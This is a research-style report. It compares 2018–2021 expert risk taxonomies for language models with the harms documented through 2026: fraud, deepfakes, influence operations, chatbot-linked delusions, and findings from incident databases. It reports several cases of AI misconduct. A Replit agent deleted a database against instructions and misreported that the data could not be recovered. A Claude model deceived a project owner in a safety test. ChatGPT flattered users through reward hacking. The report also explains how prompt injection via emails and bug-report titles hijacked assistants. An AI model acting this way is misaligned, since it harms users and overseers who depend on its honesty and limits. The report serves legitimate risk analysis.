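Weidinger and colleagues stated what they excluded. They covered the operation of language models, so they left out harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and only briefly mentioned its environmental impact. They also excluded models that combine text with images or robotics, risks that depend on a specific application, capabilities they expected to be several years away, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

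There are good reasons to draw such boundaries. A model that controls a robot can injure someone, and assessing that danger requires engineers as well as linguists. The team might never have finished if it had waited for every kind of expertise, and covering more risks would have left less room for evidence and explanation in the 21 entries. Readers can also see from an explicit exclusion that they need to look elsewhere for those risks.

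Setting a subject aside helps only if somebody else has covered it. Dinan and colleagues excluded privacy leaks and environmental damage, but Weidinger and colleagues included both. Brundage and colleagues called the race between developers urgent in 2018 but set it aside, and it isn't among the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues listed in 2021, so neither document analyzed it.

Excluding distant capabilities has a different drawback, because it requires a forecast of how quickly the technology will improve. Authors who underestimate the pace will leave out harms that arrive while people are still using the list. Weidinger and colleagues had to make this forecast for computer code. Models in 2021 needed human help to write code that ran smoothly, but the team expected them to need less help over time and kept malicious code on the list.

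The exclusion of specific applications may have been the most damaging, because people use language models only through products. A lawyer might use a model to correct spelling, while a teenager might use the same model for company at night, and the danger depends on who uses it, for how long and for what. The taxonomy discussed chatbots in general, but most chatbots at the time didn't use large language models, and researchers who study how people interact with computers had little access to the most powerful systems.

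The team began work in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021. It warned that it had probably missed risks that "depend, for their visibility, on the passage of time", and that others would need to update the list. Testers can find a false statement about traffic law in a minute, but it takes much longer to learn how a year of daily conversation with a chatbot affects someone.

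## Language models: which harms followed, from 2020 to 2026

OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, so it saw early how people misuse a large language model. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. It then encountered spam for dubious medical products and users who acted out racist fantasies with the model.

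OpenAI had listed spam as a malicious use since 2019, but not racist role-play. Weidinger and colleagues included toxic language in their 2021 taxonomy of 21 risks, but in their example an innocent question gets an offensive answer, whereas the users who engaged in racist role-play wanted offensive answers.

OpenAI also chose a weak safeguard because it misjudged the threat. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company capped the length of text that GPT-3 could produce. In a pilot study, the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts might be the greater risk, because they can draw attention to existing misleading content.

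The review describes what users attempted but doesn't identify anyone they hurt, so these cases don't count as documented harm. The evidence for the 11 documented harms below ranges from court findings to companies' own reports. The grades refer to the 2021 taxonomy unless another list is named.

### False answers in law and medicine

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has found 2,334 court cases that cite invented material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate count, lists 100 British cases, including suspected ones.

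Invented citations seem to be becoming less common. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

Weidinger and colleagues argued that a more accurate model might do more damage because people would stop checking its answers. The falling numbers are evidence against that argument, but only for errors that anyone can expose by looking up the case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. These are much harder to count, and better models could make them harder to notice.

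This harm counts as named in advance, because Weidinger and colleagues warned that false legal advice could cost a user money or lead them to break the law. They had ordinary people in mind, and most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves.

Early risk taxonomies also warned about harm from medical advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what the chatbot had advised.

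### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its 2025 figures. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses to online crime. Their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. Someone who never realised that a chatbot wrote the messages wouldn't mention AI, and the FBI says the totals may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Other victims may wrongly blame AI. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, reports that losses to impostor scams have nearly tripled since 2020, to $3.5 billion, but this total is even less useful for measuring AI-assisted fraud because it includes scams that didn't involve AI.

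Weidinger and colleagues expected models to save criminals money by keeping up a conversation with the victim. OpenAI has since found its own users committing this kind of fraud, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a case study of romance scams. In another report, OpenAI describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told the model to remove em dashes so their messages would look less like AI writing.

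The taxonomy counts as having named this harm, although part of the harm lies outside it. Weidinger and colleagues left out models that combine language with other media, and KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) says that criminals also use cloned voices and fake videos of victims' relatives.

### Influence operations

Automated propaganda was near the top of the early lists, and it has happened, but most of it has reached few people. OpenAI rates the campaigns it finds on a six-point scale of impact. It places a campaign in Category 2 if it is active on several platforms but there is little evidence that real people picked up its content. Few have scored higher. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centres. A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August, built around a supposed institute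 in Israel, also seems to have had a small audience (OpenAI, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026).

Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 did much better. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to write forged documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia, the operation released a fake clip in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. An Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one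 of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Its AI-written social media comments drew little response.

The harm counts as one the taxonomies named, but early experts probably overestimated how much cheap text would help such campaigns. Much of the Russian centre's output was original work by local staff, who apparently didn't know who employed them. OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. The successful part was an old technique, using a respectable front that other people trusted.

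OpenAI sees only its own users and reports only the campaigns it catches. An official denial shows that a claim spread, but not how many people believed it.

### Cyberattacks and software flaws

The best evidence on cyberattacks also comes from a developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2025 it reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but said it sometimes invented login details or exaggerated its findings, so the attackers had to check its results.

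Weidinger and colleagues expected models to need less and less human help with malicious code, so the harm counts as named. They discussed a model that writes a virus for a criminal, but not one that carries out most of the attack itself.

Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that AI would speed up the discovery of security flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. Finding a flaw helps defenders if they fix it before attackers exploit it, so the total doesn't measure damage. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so if the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too.

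### Lost work, cheating and flooded inboxes

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, those in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than other freelancers. A good record didn't protect them, and the best freelancers may have lost the most. Weidinger and colleagues had warned of something close to this, that cheap substitutes would undercut creative work, so the harm counts as named in advance.

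Authors have had less success proving such damage in court. In June 2025 a federal judge in California wrote that AI could flood the market with competing works, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it presented no meaningful evidence that this had happened to them.

The wider effect on jobs is less clear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Because these results conflict, the table leaves out general job losses.

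Cheating is better documented. The Guardian reported in 2025 that British universities had recorded nearly 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Weidinger and colleagues had mentioned cheating in one sentence, so it counts as underrated. The GPT-3 paper had listed fraudulent academic essays as a potential misuse a year earlier.

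Language models have also led people to send more text than recipients can handle. Several magazines, for example, received so many AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions online. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* calls this problem "overburdening ecosystems" and presents it as the only harm in its study of 499 incidents that earlier literature had not identified.

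Weidinger and colleagues came close to anticipating the burden that automated text places on its readers. They described how automated comments had overwhelmed an American public consultation in 2017, but treated the comments as a way to fake public opinion and didn't mention the people who had to read them. The harm therefore counts as underrated.

### Dependence, delusions and suicide

The most serious misjudgement was about what long conversations with a chatbot can do to a vulnerable person. The clearest court finding came from England, in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, less than three weeks after the taxonomy appeared, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot on Replika, a companion app, and its replies had encouraged him when he described his plan. In 2023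 the judge sentenced him to nine years, accepting that he had been psychotic and that his loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the encouragement.

Doctors have also described cases. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy. She had also been short of sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants, so the chatbot may have been only part of the cause.

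In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made the chatbot flatter users and reinforce their negative emotions. That August it acknowledged that one of its models had fallen short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of mental or emotional distress in a given week. The estimates amount to large numbers of people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

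| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Even a rare failure could affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to 1% of the users estimated to show signs of suicidal intent, that would be 12,000 people a week. The estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since many would have been ill or suicidal anyway and some may have got useful help.

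It is also hard to establish whether chatbots make people dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more.

The claims about deaths are still allegations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) says the states accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, and that it helped users kill themselves or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

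The harm counts as underrated because Weidinger and colleagues scattered it across several entries and gave disappointment as their example of psychological harm. They also cited the yea-sayer effect, which Dinan and colleagues had described five months earlier, but only in connection with stereotypes. Dinan and colleagues had applied it to users who intended to harm themselves, so their list anticipated this harm better.

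### Sexual deepfakes

People also use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. In October 2024 an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into sexual abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026.

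Sexual deepfakes count as an excluded harm because Weidinger and colleagues left out models that work with images. They said so openly and referred readers to another survey, but pornographic deepfakes had been circulating since 2017, so the taxonomy omitted a harm that was already happening. It also omitted a large share of later harms, since 280 of the 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* involved systems that produce images, video or audio. In the sexual deepfake cases where that study identified the tool, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion, which came out eight months after the taxonomy.

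### Hidden instructions

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and can't reliably tell them apart. If a user asks a model to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, the model may follow it. The programmer Simon Willison named this "prompt injection" in September 2022.

In June 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data, even if nobody clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. A real attack followed in February 2026, when somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool. It installed other software without permission and was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. A security researcher had just shown that a hidden instruction in the title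 of a bug report could hijack the AI assistant that sorted Cline's reports and expose its publishing credentials. The attacker seems to have used the same method.

Weidinger and colleagues considered users with bad intentions and models that give bad answers, but not prompt injection, in which an outsider takes over an honest user's model. The harm therefore counts as missing. A more lenient grader could count it as excluded, because Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on specific applications, and prompt injection does little damage until a product gives the model access to something valuable.

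### Agents that do damage unasked

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, as well as answer questions. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable.

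A more worrying case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested a Claude model with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model attacked a real software project and tried to deceive the person who ran it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

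The Replit deletion is the documented harm here, and it counts as excluded because Weidinger and colleagues set aside capabilities they expected to be several years away. Useful agents arrived about three years later, roughly as forecast, but people were still using the list by then. The taxonomy also contained a hint of the problem, a 2017 experiment in which two AI systems negotiating with each other learned to deceive without being designed to.

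### What the alignment papers covered

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, had been writing about such behaviour for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five ways a badly designed system could cause accidents. One was harmful side effects, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. The paper also raised the risk of agents taking actions they can't undo. This description fits the deleted database well enough for that harm to count as named, although the paper was mostly about robots and simpler learning systems.

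Reward hacking, another of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), helps to explain ChatGPT's flattery. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. The paper's example is a robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its vision. OpenAI said it had trained the flattering version of ChatGPT partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that these can favour agreeable answers. The paper described this mechanism nine years earlier, but it gave engineers no particular reason to worry about lonely or delusional users.

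In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned that a language model could learn to deceive or manipulate people because its designers had specified its goal badly. But they considered only systems that produce text, not ones that can take actions such as deleting a database.

Four of that paper's six authors, including Weidinger, also worked on the taxonomy of 21 risks later that year. The laboratory knew about both kinds of danger but put them in separate documents, so a company that used only the taxonomy as its checklist would have missed one kind.

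Adding the two alignment papers to the taxonomy raises its strict coverage from 45% to 55%, because of the harms involving agents. Pooling them with all the earlier lists for language models raises it much more.

| Documented harm | Strongest evidence | 2021 taxonomy | All lists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| False legal and medical answers | Court findings | Named | Named |
| Fraud and impersonation | Complaints to the FBI | Named | Named |
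| Covert influence operations | Company reports | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Company reports | Named | Named |
| Lost freelance work | Peer-reviewed study | Named | Named |
| Cheating by students | University records | Underrated | Named |
| Dependence, delusions and self-harm | Court finding (deaths only alleged) | Underrated | Named |
| Flooded submission systems | Incident reports | Underrated | Underrated |
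| Sexual deepfakes | Court finding | Excluded | Underrated |
| Unrequested damage by agents | Company admission | Excluded | Named |
| Hijacking by hidden instructions | Incident reports | Missing | Underrated |
| **Strict coverage** | | 5 of 11 (45%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| **Lenient coverage** | | 8 of 11 (73%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Brundage and colleagues account for two of the "underrated" grades in the last column. They expected fake videos, but mainly of politicians. They discussed attacks that fool an AI system with doctored data, but not attacks that use instructions in plain English. The 100% therefore overstates how well experts anticipated these harms, and, as with recommender systems, no single group listed them all. But for every harm in the table, at least one group of experts had considered some version of it.

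### How many of the 21 risks came true

Several other risks in the taxonomy have also led to documented harm since December 2021. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X for about 16 hours, and xAI apologised. Deloitte agreed to repay part of its A$440,000 fee for a government report that contained AI-generated errors, including invented references. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimated that AI systems would cause 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. The estimate covers all AI, so the share due to language models is uncertain.

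For other risks, there is evidence of bad behaviour but not of resulting harm. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English and were more likely to sentence them to death in hypothetical trials. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that a model could infer, with up to 85% accuracy, personal details such as income and location from people's Reddit comments. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that companion apps often used guilt or similar tactics when users tried to say goodbye. OpenAI has banned accounts that appeared to be developing surveillance tools for China, but it didn't identify any victims.

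A "no" in the table below is therefore weak evidence that the warning was wrong, especially for discrimination. Rejected job applicants rarely learn that a language model was used to screen their application, let alone that it would have treated someone else differently.

The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda disclosed people's names, addresses and bank account numbers before the taxonomy appeared, so this leak of private information doesn't count as a successful prediction.

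The taxonomy's "observed" and "anticipated" labels had almost no value for predicting which risks would lead to harm. Five of the 11 observed risks and five of the 10 anticipated ones have since led to documented harm. A company that had dealt with the observed risks first, as the labels seemed to suggest, would have put off fraud and cyberattacks to work on several problems that have so far shown up mainly in tests.

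Grok's messages and the carbon emissions don't count towards coverage. They turned up in a search for evidence of listed risks, so counting them would be circular. Including them would raise strict coverage to 54%.

| Risk in the 2021 taxonomy | Label in 2021 | Strongest later evidence | Documented harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Tests | No |
| Norms that exclude some people | Observed | Tests | No |
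| Toxic language | Observed | xAI's apology | Yes |
| Worse performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Tests | No |
| Leaks of private information | Observed | Tests | No |
| Correct guesses about private traits | Anticipated | Tests | No |
| Disclosure of other sensitive information | Anticipated | Allegations | No |
| False or misleading information | Observed | Deloitte's refund | Yes |
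| Material harm from bad information | Observed | Court sanctions, bromide poisoning | Yes |
| Leading users to act unethically or illegally | Observed | Windsor Castle case | Yes |
| Cheaper disinformation | Anticipated | OpenAI's reports | Yes |
| Fraud and manipulation | Anticipated | Complaints to the FBI | Yes |
| Code for cyberattacks or weapons | Anticipated | Anthropic's reports | Yes |
| Surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Attempts, with no known victim | No |
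| Overreliance on human-like systems | Anticipated | Windsor Castle case, medical case report | Yes |
| Exploitation of users' trust | Anticipated | Study of companion apps | No |
| Stereotypes in a chatbot's persona | Observed | Tests | No |
| Environmental cost of running models | Observed | Peer-reviewed estimate | Yes |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Conflicting studies | No |
| Damage to creative work | Anticipated | Study of freelancers | Yes |
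| Unequal access to benefits | Observed | No measured damage | No |
| **Realised share** | | | **10 of 21 (48%)** |
| **Strict coverage of the 11 later harms** | | | **5 of 11 (45%)** |
| **Lenient coverage of the 11 later harms** | | | **8 of 11 (73%)** |

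## What incident databases show about expert risk lists

Each technology's score is based on four to eleven harms, and another grader might have chosen different ones. Incident databases allow a broader check because they hold hundreds or thousands of cases that other people collected. Several research teams have compared these databases with what experts and companies wrote about risk. Most of their results show which risks people write about most, not whether a list named a harm before it happened.

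### How the two main collections work

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, which volunteer editors review and group by incident. In one early entry, a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. An allegation is enough for an entry, so the database is weaker evidence than the inquiries and court findings behind many of the earlier grades.

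In January 2025 the AI Incident Database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, and Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts another 148 entries from May to July. Sorting so many cases by hand is slow. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), only 214 of more than 750 incidents had labels from one of the database's main harm taxonomies. Researchers now mostly use language models to sort incidents.

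Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of expert risk taxonomies. They found the first 43 by searching more than 17,000 papers and reports, and the repository now holds 74. To combine the taxonomies, they started with a 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy and tried to file every other risk under its six areas. When risks didn't fit, they changed the categories and tried again.

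The risks that most often failed to fit the six existing domains were failures and limitations of AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and poor governance, including races between developers. Slattery and colleagues created a seventh domain for the first and expanded existing domains to cover the other two. The resulting taxonomy has 24 subdomains. The risks that had not fit include two gaps described earlier, prompt injection and the race between developers.

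The average taxonomy in the repository covers only a third of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters of the taxonomies discuss failures of AI systems, but only 7% mention the risks of several AI systems interacting. Some taxonomies are deliberately narrow, so low coverage isn't always an oversight.

### Developers, researchers and incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the closest existing comparison between experts' concerns and recorded incidents. It includes the concerns of developers as well as researchers, using model cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. A model card describes a model and its limitations.

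Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers mentioned in model cards with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. Of 461,181 model cards, 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. The other 9,668 sections contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

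| Type of risk or harm | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or failures of AI systems | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

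(The researchers' figure in the first row is what remains after subtracting the other five.)

Malicious use and misinformation together make up 35% of incidents, but only 23% of researchers' risks and 14% of developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot and suggest that both groups struggle to predict how people will behave. Socioeconomic and environmental harm makes up more than four times as large a share of researchers' risks as of incidents. Rao and colleagues see this gap as a sign that researchers are forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

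GPT-4o, a language model, did most of the sorting. It agreed with human readers 90% of the time when it picked out risks from a sample of 50 model cards, and 84% of the time when it sorted 50 risks into categories. On the MIT repository's risks, which people had already labelled, it chose the same domain 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved risks that belonged in two domains. For incidents, Rao and colleagues ran the model three times and kept any category it chose at least twice, which tests its consistency but not its accuracy.

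These error rates matter most for the smaller gaps. The comparison uses human labels for the researchers' risks and GPT-4o's labels for the incidents. When tested on the researchers' risks, GPT-4o labelled 32 of them, at least 3% of the total, as malicious use when people had filed them elsewhere. If it made this error as often with incidents, that could explain more than half of the five-point gap between 17% and 22%, but not the 14-point gap for socioeconomic and environmental harm.

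The choice of incidents also affects the findings. Velázquez and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used language models to sort 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI. They found that most harms were not malicious and that the victim was usually the person using the system. By contrast, in the 499 incidents that *A Closer Look* itself examined, malicious use contributed to 198 (40%), more than any other cause, and most victims weren't using the system. Many were people whose faces appeared in deepfakes.

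The second study attributes the contrast to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, but the studies also used different methods. Two people sorted the 499 incidents by hand, and when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed the worst case. For instance, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. An expert list that concentrates on accidents would match the first set of incidents well but the second poorly.

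### Why a share of mentions is not a forecast

A risk's share of a list depends on how finely the experts divided it. Suppose a taxonomy has 20 entries, with five for different kinds of bias and one for fraud. Bias gets 25% of the entries and fraud gets 5%, even if the experts expected fraud to do the most damage. People also copy model cards from each other, so the developers' figures can overstate how many of them independently predicted a risk. The 37,401 mentions cover only 2,863 distinct risks, an average of about 13 mentions each.

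"Blind spot" is also too strong a term, because researchers did foresee malicious use. It accounts for 17% of the entries in their collection, which includes every domain in the table, and OpenAI and others warned of automated fraud years before the recent wave of it. The comparison shows only that researchers gave malicious use less space than the news did.

The timing also makes the comparison a poor test of foresight. Nearly all the taxonomies in the MIT repository appeared after 2020, while the incident record goes back to at least 2015, so many of the experts could have read about the incidents before they wrote their lists.

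An explicit ranking avoids the problem of how finely experts divide their entries. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) tested a ranking from OWASP, a software security organisation. They both help run its list of language model risks. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 risks by importance, and Lambros and Wilson ranked the same risks by how often they occurred in 6,639 incidents, after correcting for errors in sorting the incidents. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 90% interval ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no more than they would by chance.

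Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came 12th in the incident ranking, and misinformation, which they ranked 13th, came second. A rare risk can still be important, so these differences don't show that the practitioners were wrong. Lambros and Wilson suggest that companies defend actively against prompt injection because it is so well known, which would keep successful attacks rare. If so, the warnings partly explain its low incident rank.

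### What companies disclosed beforehand

One study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), does check what a list contained before each incident. It used the MIT repository's 24 subdomains to match 1,901 incidents to reports that the companies involved had filed before and after. Companies on American stock markets must use these reports to tell investors about important risks.

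In 45% of cases, a company involved had already disclosed that type of risk. This measure is similar to lenient coverage as defined earlier, except that it counts incidents instead of distinct harms. It is generous because a vague sentence is enough for a match. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure of an incident in which its chatbot made things up. In a sample of 94 matches, one of the two language models that checked them classified 46 as involving a passage about the same kind of system and harm. If the same proportion holds for all matches, specific warnings covered only about 22% of cases.

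Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 62% of incidents where a system failed or came under attack, but in only 1% of those involving damage to society, such as disinformation or concentrated power. These figures are weak evidence of what companies foresaw, because the reports exist to protect investors. A company may foresee a harm to the public and leave it out because it doesn't expect to pay for it.

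Coverage has improved. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. But the companies don't seem to have learned mainly from their own failures. Only 6% of companies' first disclosures of a type of risk came within a year after a similar incident of their own. More than a quarter came in the first three months of 2024, when Allmendinger and colleagues think companies were responding together to the release of ChatGPT.

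The study also shows that a score depends on how finely risks are categorized. With the 24 subdomains, 50% of incidents involved a risk that the company never disclosed. The figure falls to 42% with the seven broader domains, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as a match.

### What reaches the news

All these incident counts depend largely on what journalists and others choose to report. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* points out that its two source databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. Sensational cases such as deepfakes probably appear too often. Secret use of AI at work or in studies probably appears too rarely, because people have a reason to hide it. Allmendinger and colleagues add that the databases overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

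Incident databases that rely on news reports miss most slow harms. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the AI Incident Database has never recorded more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in a year. Carbon emissions from AI, for example, have no single date or victim for a journalist to write about. So Rao and colleagues would have found a gap between the researchers' 18% and the incidents' 4% whether or not the researchers were right to worry.

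The share of incidents involving malicious use also differs between databases. It was 22% in Rao and colleagues' sample, but 43% among the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from three databases. About two-thirds of those 9,001 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor's software groups related news stories automatically, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The two samples also end more than a year and a half apart, so part of the difference may reflect a real rise in misuse.

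The databases differ much more on cyberattacks and weapons. These make up 18% of incidents in *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports. A page on the AI Incident Database sorts 988 of its incidents into the MIT categories and puts 283 under malicious use. Of those, 193 are frauds or other targeted manipulation, 84 involve disinformation or surveillance, and only six, or 0.6% of the 988, are left for cyberattacks and weapons. Someone checking whether experts worry too much about cyberattacks could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which database they used.

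Voluntary incident reporting is much older in aviation than in AI. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA, which runs one aviation reporting system, says its reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. The reports are still valuable because a single one can reveal a danger nobody had considered. AI incident databases are useful for the same reason, but less useful for judging whether experts gave each danger the right amount of attention.

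### Overreliance and the limits of fixed categories

Incident counts can mislead by making researchers' concern about overreliance on AI look excessive. Overreliance and loss of human agency together accounted for 2% of incidents in January 2025, or about 17 cases, compared with 7% of the risks researchers listed. But this category includes emotional dependence on chatbots, and underestimating that risk was part of the most serious misjudgement in the 2021 language model taxonomy.

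The domain covering overreliance and loss of agency probably still accounts for a small share of incidents. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's page listed 948 of its 988 sorted incidents under the five largest domains. The other 40 cover both this domain and socioeconomic and environmental harm, so its share is at most about 4%. However, TIME reports that incidents in this domain, including cases of psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

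Dependence on chatbots is hard to count partly because it develops in private over many conversations, and usually becomes news only after a death, a crime or a lawsuit. News coverage could miss many cases, judging by OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of attachment to ChatGPT.

The sorting also hides some cases, because the MIT project's language model must assign each incident to one category. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, the incident could belong under overreliance, but it also fits the MIT definition of toxic content, which covers harmful advice and encouragement. If the model files it under toxic content, it is not counted under overreliance.

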